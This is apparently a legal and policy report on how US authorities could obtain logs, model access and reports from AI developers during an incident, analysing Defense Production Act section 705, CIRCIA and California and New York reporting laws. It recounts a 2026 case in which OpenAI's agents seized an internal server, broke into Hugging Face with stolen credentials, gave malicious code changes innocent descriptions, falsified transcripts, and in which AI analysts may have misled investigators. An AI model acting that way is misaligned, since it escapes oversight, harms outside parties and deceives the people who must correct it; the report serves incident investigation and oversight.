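| Form of access | Speed | Depth of evidence | Risk of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy for the government | Minutes or hours to transfer, perhaps weeks to set up without preparation | Greatest: any test, including of the model's internals, without the developer watching | Highest |
| Supervised work on the developer's premises | Hours to days | High, if the developer makes the model available | Low |
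| A special interface with safeguards off | Minutes if it already exists, otherwise days or more | Good on behaviour, with internals only if the interface exposes them | Low for the weights, but someone could steal the login |
| Tests run by the developer on instruction | Hours | Limited to what the authority thinks to order and the developer reports | Little or none added |

A government copy of the weights would let the authority work independently of the developer. It could run tests the developer would rather avoid, and continue if the developer shut down or attackers controlled its systems. But nobody can recall stolen weights, so the authority would have to protect its copy to the same standard as the developer, starting in the middle of an emergency. A copy makes sense only when the developer is hostile, compromised or about to disappear. Open-weight models are an exception because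 anyone can already download them, although the authority must check that the version involved in the incident was not modified after release.

Working on the premises avoids the extra copy and can start quickly. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and was on site that evening. Over three visits it questioned nine researchers in some depth, which it could not have done through an interface. But it could not search OpenAI's infrastructure itself and had to ask for each dataset. A binding order could give officials wider access than a voluntary agreement does, including the right to choose the datasets.

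A special interface is a good option if someone has built it beforehand. Ezell and colleagues propose versions that expose some or all of the model's internals, with technical support from the developer. EU law lets the Commission request access to certain models through an interface. If the model's safeguards are off, anyone who steals the login can use the model for attacks without obtaining the weights, though the developer can cancel the login.

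Tests by the developer's own staff are the best choice for the first day, because the staff already have the hardware and software. An official can specify the exact input, watch the run and take away the raw output. However, the developer might use a different version of the model or leave out a safeguard setting. Repeating a few of the tests later on the premises would help to catch this. Asking for the output of every run would also help, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt and the developer could otherwise hand over only the most reassuring answer.

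### Searching millions of steps

Logs are easier to send than to read. The agents' transcripts in the Hugging Face case were often many millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that models process). If 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, the set would contain 6.5 billion tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 160 working years to read it.

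Software can make one pass through those 6.5 billion tokens in minutes, given enough capacity. METR began with a limit of 40 million tokens a minute, at which one pass would take 2.7 hours. OpenAI later raised the limit to 400 million, which cuts the time to about 16 minutes. METR needed many passes and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits in six days. OpenAI also had to switch off safety filters that at first obstructed the analysis. Filters on commercial models had obstructed Hugging Face in the same way in July. A government without its own capacity would depend on an AI company's help to investigate an AI developer.

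One AI analyst overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the three investigators could check closely. METR also found that the analysts tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously when it used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change an innocent description. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it deliberately. Automated search is good at finding passages for a person to read. Before an official shuts down a service because of a passage found this way, somebody should read the original log, and a second model from another developer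 should repeat the search.

A narrow first request can produce usable records sooner. The storage area that contained the agents' message board had about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million were pieces of just over 70,000 messages and files. An authority that demanded the whole storage area would have had to work this out for itself, but a request for messages from the previous 72 hours that mentioned Hugging Face credentials could have given it something to act on the same day.

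A narrow request may turn up only what the company already suspects. For METR's first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for known signs of the break-in. METR learned a lot from them but mistook the name PHASEONE for a stage of a project. On the third visit, it had 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for use of the message board, and learned that PHASEONE was an agent's name. The agent it usually referred to had coordinated hundreds of others. An investigator would need to know this to explain the attack, though not to stop it.

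An authority can get much of the benefit of both by ordering the company to preserve everything and hand over a small part first. The order should state the search rule, so that officials know what the search would miss. They can then test whether the set is complete. METR, for example, picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. If a similar check found only half of the authors, the authority would know within hours that it had to widen the request.

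## Section 705 of the US Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began, so that the President could direct American industry towards military needs. Title I, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026, lets the President require a company to fill the government's orders before those of its other customers. Section 705 lets the government demand information. The government can do this without suspecting a crime or asking a judge first, and it sets the deadline, but it has to connect each demand to the purposes of the Act. Section 705 expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

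### What the government can demand

Section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555) lets the President obtain information, require reports and record-keeping, inspect books, premises or property, and take sworn testimony. The President can do so "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so a formal letter may be enough. The Act defines a "person" as any individual, company, partnership or other organised group. The power therefore covers deployers and cloud hosts as well as developers, which helps when a cloud company holds the logs.

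The power to require record-keeping would be useful on the first day of an incident, because an official could order a developer to stop automatically deleting data while lawyers worked out what else to ask for. Unlike a preservation order under the Convention on Cybercrime, a record-keeping order could also cover future data, so the government could require a developer to start logging something it had never logged.

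| Item in the standard request | Relevant power in section 705 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trajectories and network logs | Obtaining information, inspecting records | Good |
| List of affected systems and accounts | Requiring reports | Good, even if the developer has to compile the list |
| Version, permissions and safeguards | Obtaining information, requiring reports | Good |
| An engineer to answer questions | Taking sworn testimony | Good for answers, doubtful for practical help |
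| Supervised access to the weights | Inspecting premises or property | Uncertain |

An engineer who receives a subpoena has the right to bring a lawyer and make a record of the testimony. Until Congress removed the provision in 1970, section 705 also gave immunity to people who had to testify after claiming the right not to incriminate themselves. The government can still grant immunity under a general federal law, but the agency needs the Attorney General's approval, which adds a step during an emergency.

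### Weights and live logs

No court appears to have decided whether a model's weights count as "property" that the government may inspect under section 705. The government could argue that they do, because weights are among a developer's most valuable assets and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. The developer could reply that "property" immediately follows "premises" in the text, and that Congress in 1950 was probably thinking of factories, machines and inventory.

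Even if weights are property, the power to inspect them may not include the power to run them. An inspector does not usually get to operate a machine, yet weights are of little use to investigators unless someone runs them. An official who wanted to re-create an incident would have a stronger legal basis for using the power to require reports, by having the developer run a specified test and report the full output. The developer could still object that the government may ask only for what the company already knows, not for new experiments. The objection has some force, but a company has to produce any report, and running a short test for one is not obviously different from doing a long calculation.

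Under section 705(b), a company does not have to produce documents away from where it normally keeps them if it gives the government a certified copy or agrees with the government on what the documents contain. Providing a certified copy works well for logs but badly for weights, because it creates another copy of the weights to protect. An order for inspection on the developer's premises would avoid this problem.

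A subpoena normally covers records that exist when the company answers, but an authority monitoring an active system needs new log entries as they appear. The government could probably order updated logs every hour as a series of reports. A permanent connection to the developer's systems would be harder to defend, because it looks more like surveillance than a report or an inspection. Hourly updates would be nearly as useful in most incidents. Users' messages need separate care, because federal privacy law restricts when providers may disclose them and section 705 contains no express exception to those restrictions.

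### Connecting an incident to national defense

The information must be necessary or appropriate to enforcing or administering the Act. The President judges this "in his discretion", which is broad, but the information must have some connection to the Act's purpose of national defense.

The Act defines "national defense" broadly, to include military and energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure can be "cyber-based", but it must be so vital that losing it would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health. The Act's definition of homeland security concerns terrorism.

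An incident in which AI agents disabled part of the electricity grid would easily fall under the Act. The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case. Many AI developers depend on the company, but the government would have had to argue that serious damage to it would debilitate the country. It could have argued instead that OpenAI's agents, having reached the open internet, might attack something more vital next. That argument would have been strongest while the agents were still active, when officials knew least about them.

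In 2003, Congress added another possible basis for demanding information when it amended section 705 to confirm that the government may collect information for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. A study doesn't require an emergency or any wrongdoing by the companies it covers. The first large attempt to use section 705 on AI developers relied on this provision.

### The AI reporting rule of 2023 to 2025

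President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of the most powerful AI models. Developers had to describe their training plans, who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey in early 2024.

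In September 2024, the bureau proposed a permanent rule. A company would have had to report if it trained, or planned to train within six months, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the elementary calculations that computers perform. The rule also covered clusters with fast internal networks and a theoretical speed above 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. The two thresholds were related:

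*10<sup>26</sup> operations ÷ 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days*

A cluster just above its threshold could therefore train a model just above the model threshold in under twelve days at full theoretical speed, though real training runs are less efficient. Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter, then had 30 days to answer its questions and seven days to answer any follow-up.

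This timetable suited routine monitoring of the industry but would have done little in an emergency. If the rule had been in force in July 2026 and the bureau had sent OpenAI questions on 21 July, the day the company announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, the answers would have been due on 20 August. Answers to any follow-up questions sent that day would have been due on 27 August, a day after OpenAI voluntarily published its technical report. The rule might still have helped, because officials would already have known which models existed, how OpenAI protected their weights, and whom to call.

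President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finalized the rule. The revocation did not change section 705, so he or a later President could order a similar collection while the section remains in force.

### Is this a misuse of a production law?

Critics of the 2023 order argued that Congress wrote the Act to get things made, and that safety reports do not serve that purpose. On this view, a power to demand information from any company whose products might matter to national defense would cover almost every company. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, more broadly criticises administrations of both parties for using the Act to subsidise favoured industries under an ever-expanding definition of national defense. Courts have also become less willing to find large new powers in old statutes. In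 *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political significance.

One argument for applying section 705 to AI developers is that Congress did not limit it to manufacturers or government contractors. Congress also declared in the Act's statement of policy that departments should continuously assess whether industry can meet the country's needs in peacetime and in emergencies. A department that buys AI models for military use has to know whether they are reliable, whether an enemy could steal them, and whether they follow instructions. Safety tests help answer all three questions. Congress strengthened this argument in 2003, when it amended the Act to confirm that the government may study an industry before it orders anything.

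The reply is convincing for a general survey of AI developers but less so for 72 hours of one company's logs, which would reveal a lot about a particular failure and little about the industrial base. The 2003 amendment only gives an example of what section 705 allows, so a demand for logs does not have to be part of a study, but it does have to serve some other purpose under the Act. The safest course would be to name a decision that the logs would inform, such as which damaged infrastructure needs priority supplies for repair, because a demand that mentioned only "AI safety" would likely be challenged.

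### The procedure inside government

President Obama's 2012 Executive Order 13603 lets department heads use section 705 when carrying out their own functions under the Act and delegate this power to their officials, so the President does not have to sign each demand. The Commerce Department covers most industries not assigned to another department. President Trump amended these arrangements twice in 2026, and the September change let the Interior and Energy departments separately use certain powers over energy, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

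A President can also make a special delegation at short notice. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, President Trump gave the health secretary powers to prevent hoarding on 23 March 2020, and four days later gave wider powers to the health and homeland security secretaries. In an AI emergency, a President could authorise whichever department had the best technical staff.

Before the government can demand information, a responsible official must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. Neither step should take long in an emergency, because the scope can fit on one page and officials can telephone the few agencies likely to have received the same logs. In July 2026 they would have had to ask the FBI, since Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement. That report could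 not have contained OpenAI's internal records, so the government could still have demanded them.

Commerce's own procedure is in 15 CFR part 702, the regulations for its industrial-base surveys. The bureau sends a company a letter explaining what it wants and setting a deadline, and the company must give a complete answer by then. The regulations cover "other requests for information" as well as surveys, so the bureau does not have to write to a whole industry, though it normally does. In November 2026, the War Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing defense parts, according to Newsroom America.

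A survey of that size also falls under the Paperwork Reduction Act. An agency that wants to ask ten or more people or companies the same questions within a year must first get clearance from the White House budget office. For a new survey, it normally has to invite public comments for 60 days, then allow another 30 days for comments to the budget office. Without clearance, recipients can refuse to answer without penalty.

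A survey of all frontier AI developers may need clearance even if there are fewer than ten of them, because the budget office's rules presume that a request to all or most of an industry involves ten or more. A demand to one developer about one incident is less likely to need it. The law also exempts investigations of specific companies, criminal investigations and intelligence work. For an urgent survey of many developers, the bureau can request emergency clearance, which lasts up to 180 days. The bureau has also had a standing clearance for industrial-base surveys, which can let it skip a new round of public comments if its questions fit.

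### How long companies get to answer

Past requests show that this process is usually slow. In September 2021, during a chip shortage, the Commerce Department gave chip makers and their customers 45 days to answer questions about stocks and orders. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she could compel companies that did not cooperate. In January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security began a compulsory survey on the use of older types of chips, and it published its findings that December.

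A 2011 survey is closer to what an AI incident would require. Bloomberg reported that year that Commerce had used the Act to make telecommunications companies, including AT&T and Verizon, describe the foreign equipment in their networks. Commerce also asked about security incidents, such as the discovery of unauthorised hardware. This is a precedent for using section 705 to ask companies about breaches of their own systems. But Commerce surveyed an industry over several months, and nobody seems to have tested in court whether the government could demand the same answers overnight.

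Section 705 sets no minimum time to answer. The table compares four routes. The times for the emergency routes are estimates that assume the company complies.

| Route | Before the demand goes out | Time to answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New survey of ten or more companies | At least 90 days | 30 to 45 days | At least 120 to 135 days |
| Survey under a standing clearance | Days to weeks | 30 to 45 days | Five weeks or more |
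| Survey with emergency clearance | Days | Several days | One to two weeks |
| Demand to one developer about one incident | One or two days | One day for simple items, three or more for logs | Two to five days or more |

A demand to one developer could therefore be about thirty times faster than a new survey. To move that quickly, Commerce would need to prepare in advance a draft order, a definition of scope with blanks for the details, and a list of the right people to contact at each developer. It would also need staff who could read an agent's logs. The deadlines should differ by item, because a one-day deadline for a complete set of trajectories would be unreasonable and give the developer a good argument in court.

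### If the developer refuses

Section 705 does not authorize search or seizure. If a company ignores a subpoena, the government asks a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further disobedience as contempt. The government can file in any district where the company is based or does business, so it could have prosecutors ready near the developer's headquarters. The next section of the Act also lets the government seek an injunction as soon as it believes that someone is about to break the law, without posting the financial bond that private parties usually need. If a developer announced on Monday that it would ignore a Wednesday deadline, the government could take it to court on Tuesday, though the judge might not rule before the deadline.

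Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. General federal sentencing law can raise the maximum fine for a company to $200,000, still a small sum for a large AI developer. Prison would worry an executive more, but prosecutors would have to prove that the refusal was wilful, and a developer that went to court with a serious argument about the Act's scope would have a good defence. The criminal penalty is most useful against someone who destroys logs after being ordered to keep them.

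Developers also have a reason to want a formal order. Section 707 protects anyone who complies with an order under the Act from liability for damages, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A developer that voluntarily handed over a customer's logs might face a claim for breach of contract, but it would have a strong defence if Commerce had ordered the disclosure. Even when voluntary cooperation is good, an agency might therefore issue an order, with the developer's agreement, to obtain records that belong partly to customers.

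### Confidentiality and warnings

A developer can ask the government to treat its information as confidential. Officials then cannot disclose it unless the President or his delegate finds that secrecy would harm national defense. An official who deliberately breaks this rule can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both, the same penalties a company faces for refusing to comply.

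These penalties should reassure a developer worried about trade secrets, but they could delay warnings. If the developer has asked for confidential treatment of the whole response, an official needs the developer's consent or a formal finding before using the list of affected accounts to warn anyone. The demand should therefore include a request that the developer put the list in a separate document and agree in advance that officials may contact the people on it.

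Sharing with other agencies is probably easier. In 1953, Congress expressly banned disclosure of the Office of Price Stabilization's records "to another Federal agency". The general rule has no such words, which suggests that Commerce could share logs with the FBI or CISA if those agencies keep them confidential. Commerce would be wise to get a written legal opinion before an emergency, because officials who face prison if this reading is wrong may not want to rely on an inference from missing words.

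### When the power expires

The Defense Production Act has always been temporary. The U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* (50 U.S.C. 4564) ends most of it on a fixed date, which Congress has moved dozens of times. In November 2025, Congress moved the date from 30 September 2025 to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The Act had lapsed for several weeks by then. In December 2025, the annual defense law moved the date to 30 September 2026.

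Section 2004 of a stopgap budget law, which the Congressional Record (2026) reproduces in full, moved the Act's expiry date from September 30, 2026 to December 11, 2026. President Trump signed the law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Four provisions of the Act will remain in force even if the rest expires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). They include the protection from liability in section 707 and the review of foreign investments, but not section 705.

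Section 705 gives the President the power to obtain information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". A government lawyer could argue that these words would be pointless unless the power outlived the rest of the Act. A developer could reply that Congress listed the sections that survive and left this one out. Even if the government won that argument, it could use the information only to enforce or administer the Act. After expiry, that might cover an old contract or a violation committed while the Act was in force, but it would be a poor basis for investigating an AI incident that began after the Act had ended.

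Lapses can last much longer than a few weeks. The Act expired in October 1990, during the build-up to the Gulf War, and Congress did not renew it until the following August, backdating the renewal to the day of the lapse. Backdating may restore legal continuity, but it cannot recover logs that a developer deleted during the lapse, and the Constitution does not allow prosecutors to punish a refusal that was lawful when it happened.

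H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), is before Congress and would renew the Defense Production Act for longer, to 2031. As introduced, it would also renumber section 705 as section 305, raise the maximum fine in that section to $100,000, and send civil challenges to actions under the Defense Production Act directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Skipping the district courts could shorten a dispute, though the bill sets no deadline for the appeals court to decide.

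Other parts of the bill would make it harder to demand information from AI developers. The President could obtain only information that is "necessary", whereas he can now also obtain information that is "appropriate" in his discretion. Information for industry studies would have to be "essential". He could not use the power to obtain sensitive personal information, which the bill defines as information whose disclosure could cause an individual substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. Prompts and agent trajectories often contain such information, and a list of affected accounts may too. A developer would have to remove it before answering, or could cite it as a reason to delay. The bill as introduced has no exception for emergencies or for information that officials need to warn the person concerned, either of which would solve much of this problem.

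Congress could also renew the Act through the annual defense bill, as it did in 2025. A draft amendment published in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have added language from H.R. 7688 to that bill. The text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is dated 8 December, three days before the Defense Production Act expires, and was not yet law on that date. An official who wanted to use section 705 after 11 December would have to check both the expiry date and the section's wording, since the same law could change both.

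## US incident-reporting laws: CIRCIA, California and New York

An official can use a power such as section 705 only after somebody has noticed an incident and worked out which company to ask. A reporting duty requires the company to report the incident itself. Congress created one for cyber incidents in March 2022, in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), but it does not bind private companies yet. California and New York have passed laws aimed specifically at AI developers. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

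### CIRCIA's duties have not started

CIRCIA's reporting duties begin on dates that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, must set in a final rule (U.S. Code, *Required reporting of certain cyber incidents*). CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. In June 2026 it held another round of meetings with industry. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) discusses what the final rule might contain, based on those meetings.

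CISA sent the final CIRCIA rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and private companies do so voluntarily. On 7 December, the White House told regulators to find ways to encourage companies to voluntarily share more threat information, according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026).

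The law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the White House budget office has often cleared final rules within a few weeks. Approval could come soon, though companies may get time to prepare before the duties apply. The final text is not public, so the 2024 proposal is the best available guide to the details the Act leaves to the rule, but CISA may have changed it considerably.

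### Who would have to report

CIRCIA applies to "covered entities" in critical infrastructure sectors, which include energy, health care, finance and information technology. Under CISA's proposal, an organisation in one of these sectors would be covered if it was larger than a small business or met any of the listed sector-specific criteria.

A large AI developer would probably be covered because of its size alone. A small one would be covered if it knowingly supplied information technology to the federal government, or if it sold software with privileged access to computers or networks, which many AI agents have. Many deployers would themselves be covered, including hospitals with at least 100 beds and banks.

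A covered entity would have to report only a "substantial" cyber incident. The proposal counts an incident as substantial if it causes any of the following:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the entity's systems;
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations;
- a disruption of its business or its ability to deliver goods and services;
- unauthorised access that came through a cloud host, another outside provider or a compromised supplier.

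A near miss does not count, because the U.S. Code excludes events that imminently, but not actually, jeopardise a system. The proposal also excludes tests that the system's owner requested.

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) describes an incident as something that jeopardises information or a system "without lawful authority". That phrase matters most for AI incidents because Congress was thinking of intruders, and an AI system can do a great deal of harm without intruding on any system.

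### What CISA would receive

The company would have 72 hours to report after it "reasonably believes" that a covered incident has occurred. Congress barred CISA from requiring a report sooner. Because the 72 hours start with that belief, a company that takes three weeks to notice an incident can still report on time. A company that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was otherwise too minor to report.

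Under the proposal, the report would cover much of the standard request, but in summary form. The company would describe the affected systems, when the incident began, how the attacker got in, what kinds of information it took, and which other systems the compromised ones had communicated with. It would also supply samples of any malicious software and name a contact for CISA to call. The report would not have to include raw logs, and none of the required items would give CISA access to a model's weights.

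The preservation duty would be more useful to an AI investigation than the report itself. The company would have to start preserving relevant logs, network traffic records, memory captures and copies of affected machines as soon as it reasonably believed that an incident had occurred, without waiting for an order. It would have to keep them for at least two years after its last required report. The records include the number of bytes that left the network, which could reveal a theft of weights.

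CISA's proposed rule does not mention prompts or agent trajectories. Its list of logs is open-ended, so CISA could argue that a developer must keep a trajectory that shows how an attacker got in. Naming trajectories in the final rule would make that argument unnecessary. Like a preservation demand, the duty to keep records would cover only those that already exist.

### If the company does not report

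Before it can issue a subpoena, CISA needs reason to believe that a covered entity has failed to report an incident, though a news story can be enough. It must then ask the company for information and wait 72 hours, according to the U.S. Code. CISA's director can issue a subpoena only if the company gives no answer or an inadequate one.

*72 hours to report + 72 hours to answer the request = 144 hours, or six days*

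| Time since the company reasonably believed there was an incident | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 hours | The reporting clock starts, and the company must preserve its records |
| 72 hours | The report is due |
| Just after 72 hours, at the earliest | CISA requests information |
| Just after 144 hours, at the earliest | The director issues a subpoena |
| Later | The company answers, appeals or refuses |

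CISA could achieve 144 hours only if it sent the request the moment the report became overdue and had the subpoena ready to sign. Suppose instead that it hears of the incident from the press two days after the deadline, takes a day to prepare the request, and gives the company three days to answer the subpoena. The information would then arrive on day 12:

*72 + 48 + 24 + 72 + 72 = 288 hours*

The events of July show why this is too slow. OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July, after its agents had taken over an internal server. If CIRCIA had been in force and had covered that event, the report would have been due at 19:50 on 8 July, about 57 hours before the agents began extracting data from Hugging Face. That report might have led CISA to ask whether the agents could still reach the internet. The earliest possible subpoena would have come at 19:50 on 11 July, more than 15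 hours after the extraction began, so it could only have helped to investigate the damage.

CISA's director must approve each subpoena and cannot delegate the decision. An electronic subpoena is invalid without a digital signature that proves it came from CISA. Both requirements take little work to meet, but CISA should set up the signature before an emergency.

Under the proposal, the director would set the deadline for answering the subpoena, and the company could appeal within seven days by asking the director to withdraw it. The proposal sets no deadline for deciding the appeal and does not specify whether the company must answer in the meantime. If the company still refused, the director could refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. The court could punish continued refusal as contempt.

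CIRCIA sets no fine for failing to report, but a developer with government customers might worry about losing them, because the proposal would require the director to refer serious non-compliance to the officials who can bar companies from federal contracts. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully lied in a report could also face criminal prosecution.

A subpoena could require more information than the original report. The proposal would let CISA demand documents, data, images and spoken or written answers, so it could probably obtain raw logs and question an engineer. But CISA could demand only what it needed to establish whether a covered incident had occurred, obtain the contents of the missing report, and assess the effects on national security, the economy, or public health and safety. Running experiments on a model would be hard to justify on these grounds.

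The subpoena power is also weakest against a company that reports promptly but says little. CISA would have to argue that a report missing required details does not count as a report under the Act. The argument is reasonable, but a company could dispute it for longer than an emergency lasts.

### Three tests of CIRCIA's coverage

If criminals broke into a developer's network and copied its weights, the developer would have suffered a serious loss of confidentiality and would have to report it if CIRCIA's final rule covers AI developers. If the criminals got in through a cloud company, that company might also have to report its own incident. If the developer blocked the theft before anyone got in, neither would have to report.

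If a developer's agent breaks into another company, CIRCIA places any duty to report on the victim, because the duty falls on the entity that "experiences" the incident. Hugging Face would have had to report the July attack by OpenAI's agents if the company met the size test or one of the other criteria. OpenAI would have had no duty to report it.

OpenAI might still have had to report what the agents did inside its own network. It had authorised the test, so it could have argued that nothing there happened "without lawful authority". The better reading is that permission to attack practice targets does not extend to taking over the server that runs the test. But Congress did not write the Act with a company whose own software breaks into its systems in mind, and CISA could settle the question with one sentence in the final rule.

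The victim's report may not identify the developer. If Hugging Face had reported the attack to CISA on 16 July, CISA would have learned of the attack but not whose model was responsible, and would have had to identify that company by other means. Reports to other agencies would help a little, because once the rule is in effect, any federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident will have to pass it to CISA within 24 hours.

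**Harmful behaviour without unauthorised access.** A chatbot that gives a customer workable instructions for making a weapon has not jeopardised any information system, so nobody would have to report it under CIRCIA. The answer is less clear if an agent that a hospital has allowed to manage its records deletes them by mistake. The hospital has lost important data, and the proposal covers substantial incidents "regardless of cause". But the agent was using access the hospital had given it, so the deletion may not count as a cyber incident. The hospital might not have to report it, and the developer almost certainly would not.

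### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts the reporting duty on the developer. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, and amendments in March 2026 brought it much closer to California's law. Both laws use the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations that the Commerce Department proposed for its own reporting rule.

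| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The same threshold |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
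| Who receives the normal report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can be fined | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |

If OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible, as it says, a report would have been due in New York on 23 July and in California on 4 August. The company announced the attack on 21 July. New York's deadline is short enough to be useful during an incident that lasts a week or more, while California's ordinary deadline suits an investigation after the event. The 24-hour duty is the part of either law designed for an emergency. In California, the developer can meet it by telling an appropriate authority, such as the police, so the Office of Emergency Services may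 not be the first to know.

The deadlines matter only if the event counts as a "critical safety incident". SB 53 has four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The model must have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.
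- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

These definitions are narrow. If a leading model's weights were stolen, the developer would not have to report the theft to California until somebody was hurt. CIRCIA would fill this gap if the final rule covers AI developers.

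Only the deception category could plausibly have applied to the Hugging Face attack. No one is known to have been hurt, and nobody has put the damage near $1 billion. Some agents falsified parts of their transcripts, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could have argued that the falsification did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena's view that state laws arguably did not cover the break-in therefore seems right, although a cautious company could have reported it anyway.

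The state laws cover more than CIRCIA when a model causes harm without breaking into a computer system. A developer would have to report if its model helped someone kill more than 50 people with a biological weapon. This reporting category would not apply if the police arrested the person before the attack, because the harm would not have happened, but the police would still urgently want the developer's logs.

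New York's original text was broader than the amended Act, which closely follows California's definition. The original covered the theft or escape of weights, and a model acting without a user's request, whenever the event provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's, but the amendment removed much of the state's ability to learn of an incident before anyone was hurt.

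### Following up a state report

A California incident report can be very short. It must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe what happened in plain language, and state whether it involved a model the developer was using internally. An official would learn whom to contact but receive none of the items in the standard request.

SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services a special power to demand further information. California's Attorney General, who enforces the law, has a general power to subpoena records and witnesses when investigating violations. New York's Attorney General has a similar power when investigating repeated or persistent illegality. Either could use it to investigate a developer that hid an incident. It is less clear that they could use it when a developer has reported properly and officials need to know more, because there may be no violation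 to investigate.

California's SB 53 gives officials two other possible sources of information when a developer stays silent. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, so the outside researchers who repeatedly found traces of OpenAI's agents could have used this channel. It also protects certain employees who warn the authorities of catastrophic risks. An employee could tell officials which logs exist and how to describe them in a subpoena, although confidentiality duties may still limit which documents the employee can hand over.

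California also requires large developers to send regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Officials could learn from these summaries that an unreleased model exists, such as the prototype involved in the July attack, but the summaries would not show an agent's recent actions.

### Could federal law override the states?

In December 2025, President Trump signed an order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules. Only an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling can set aside a state law, so developers still had to comply with SB 53 after he signed the order.

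Congress has been reluctant to override the states without a replacement. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A single national reporting duty would be simpler for developers and could be better for investigators, especially if it required developers to report stolen weights before anyone was hurt. A law that only blocked the state duties would leave a gap, since CIRCIA would not replace them even when its rule takes effect. An official relying on either state law should check for state amendments and new federal legislation.

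SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal reporting requirement that is at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then comply with that instead. CIRCIA would be a poor substitute on its own because it covers different events, although its 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's 15 days.

### Are early reports worth the trouble?

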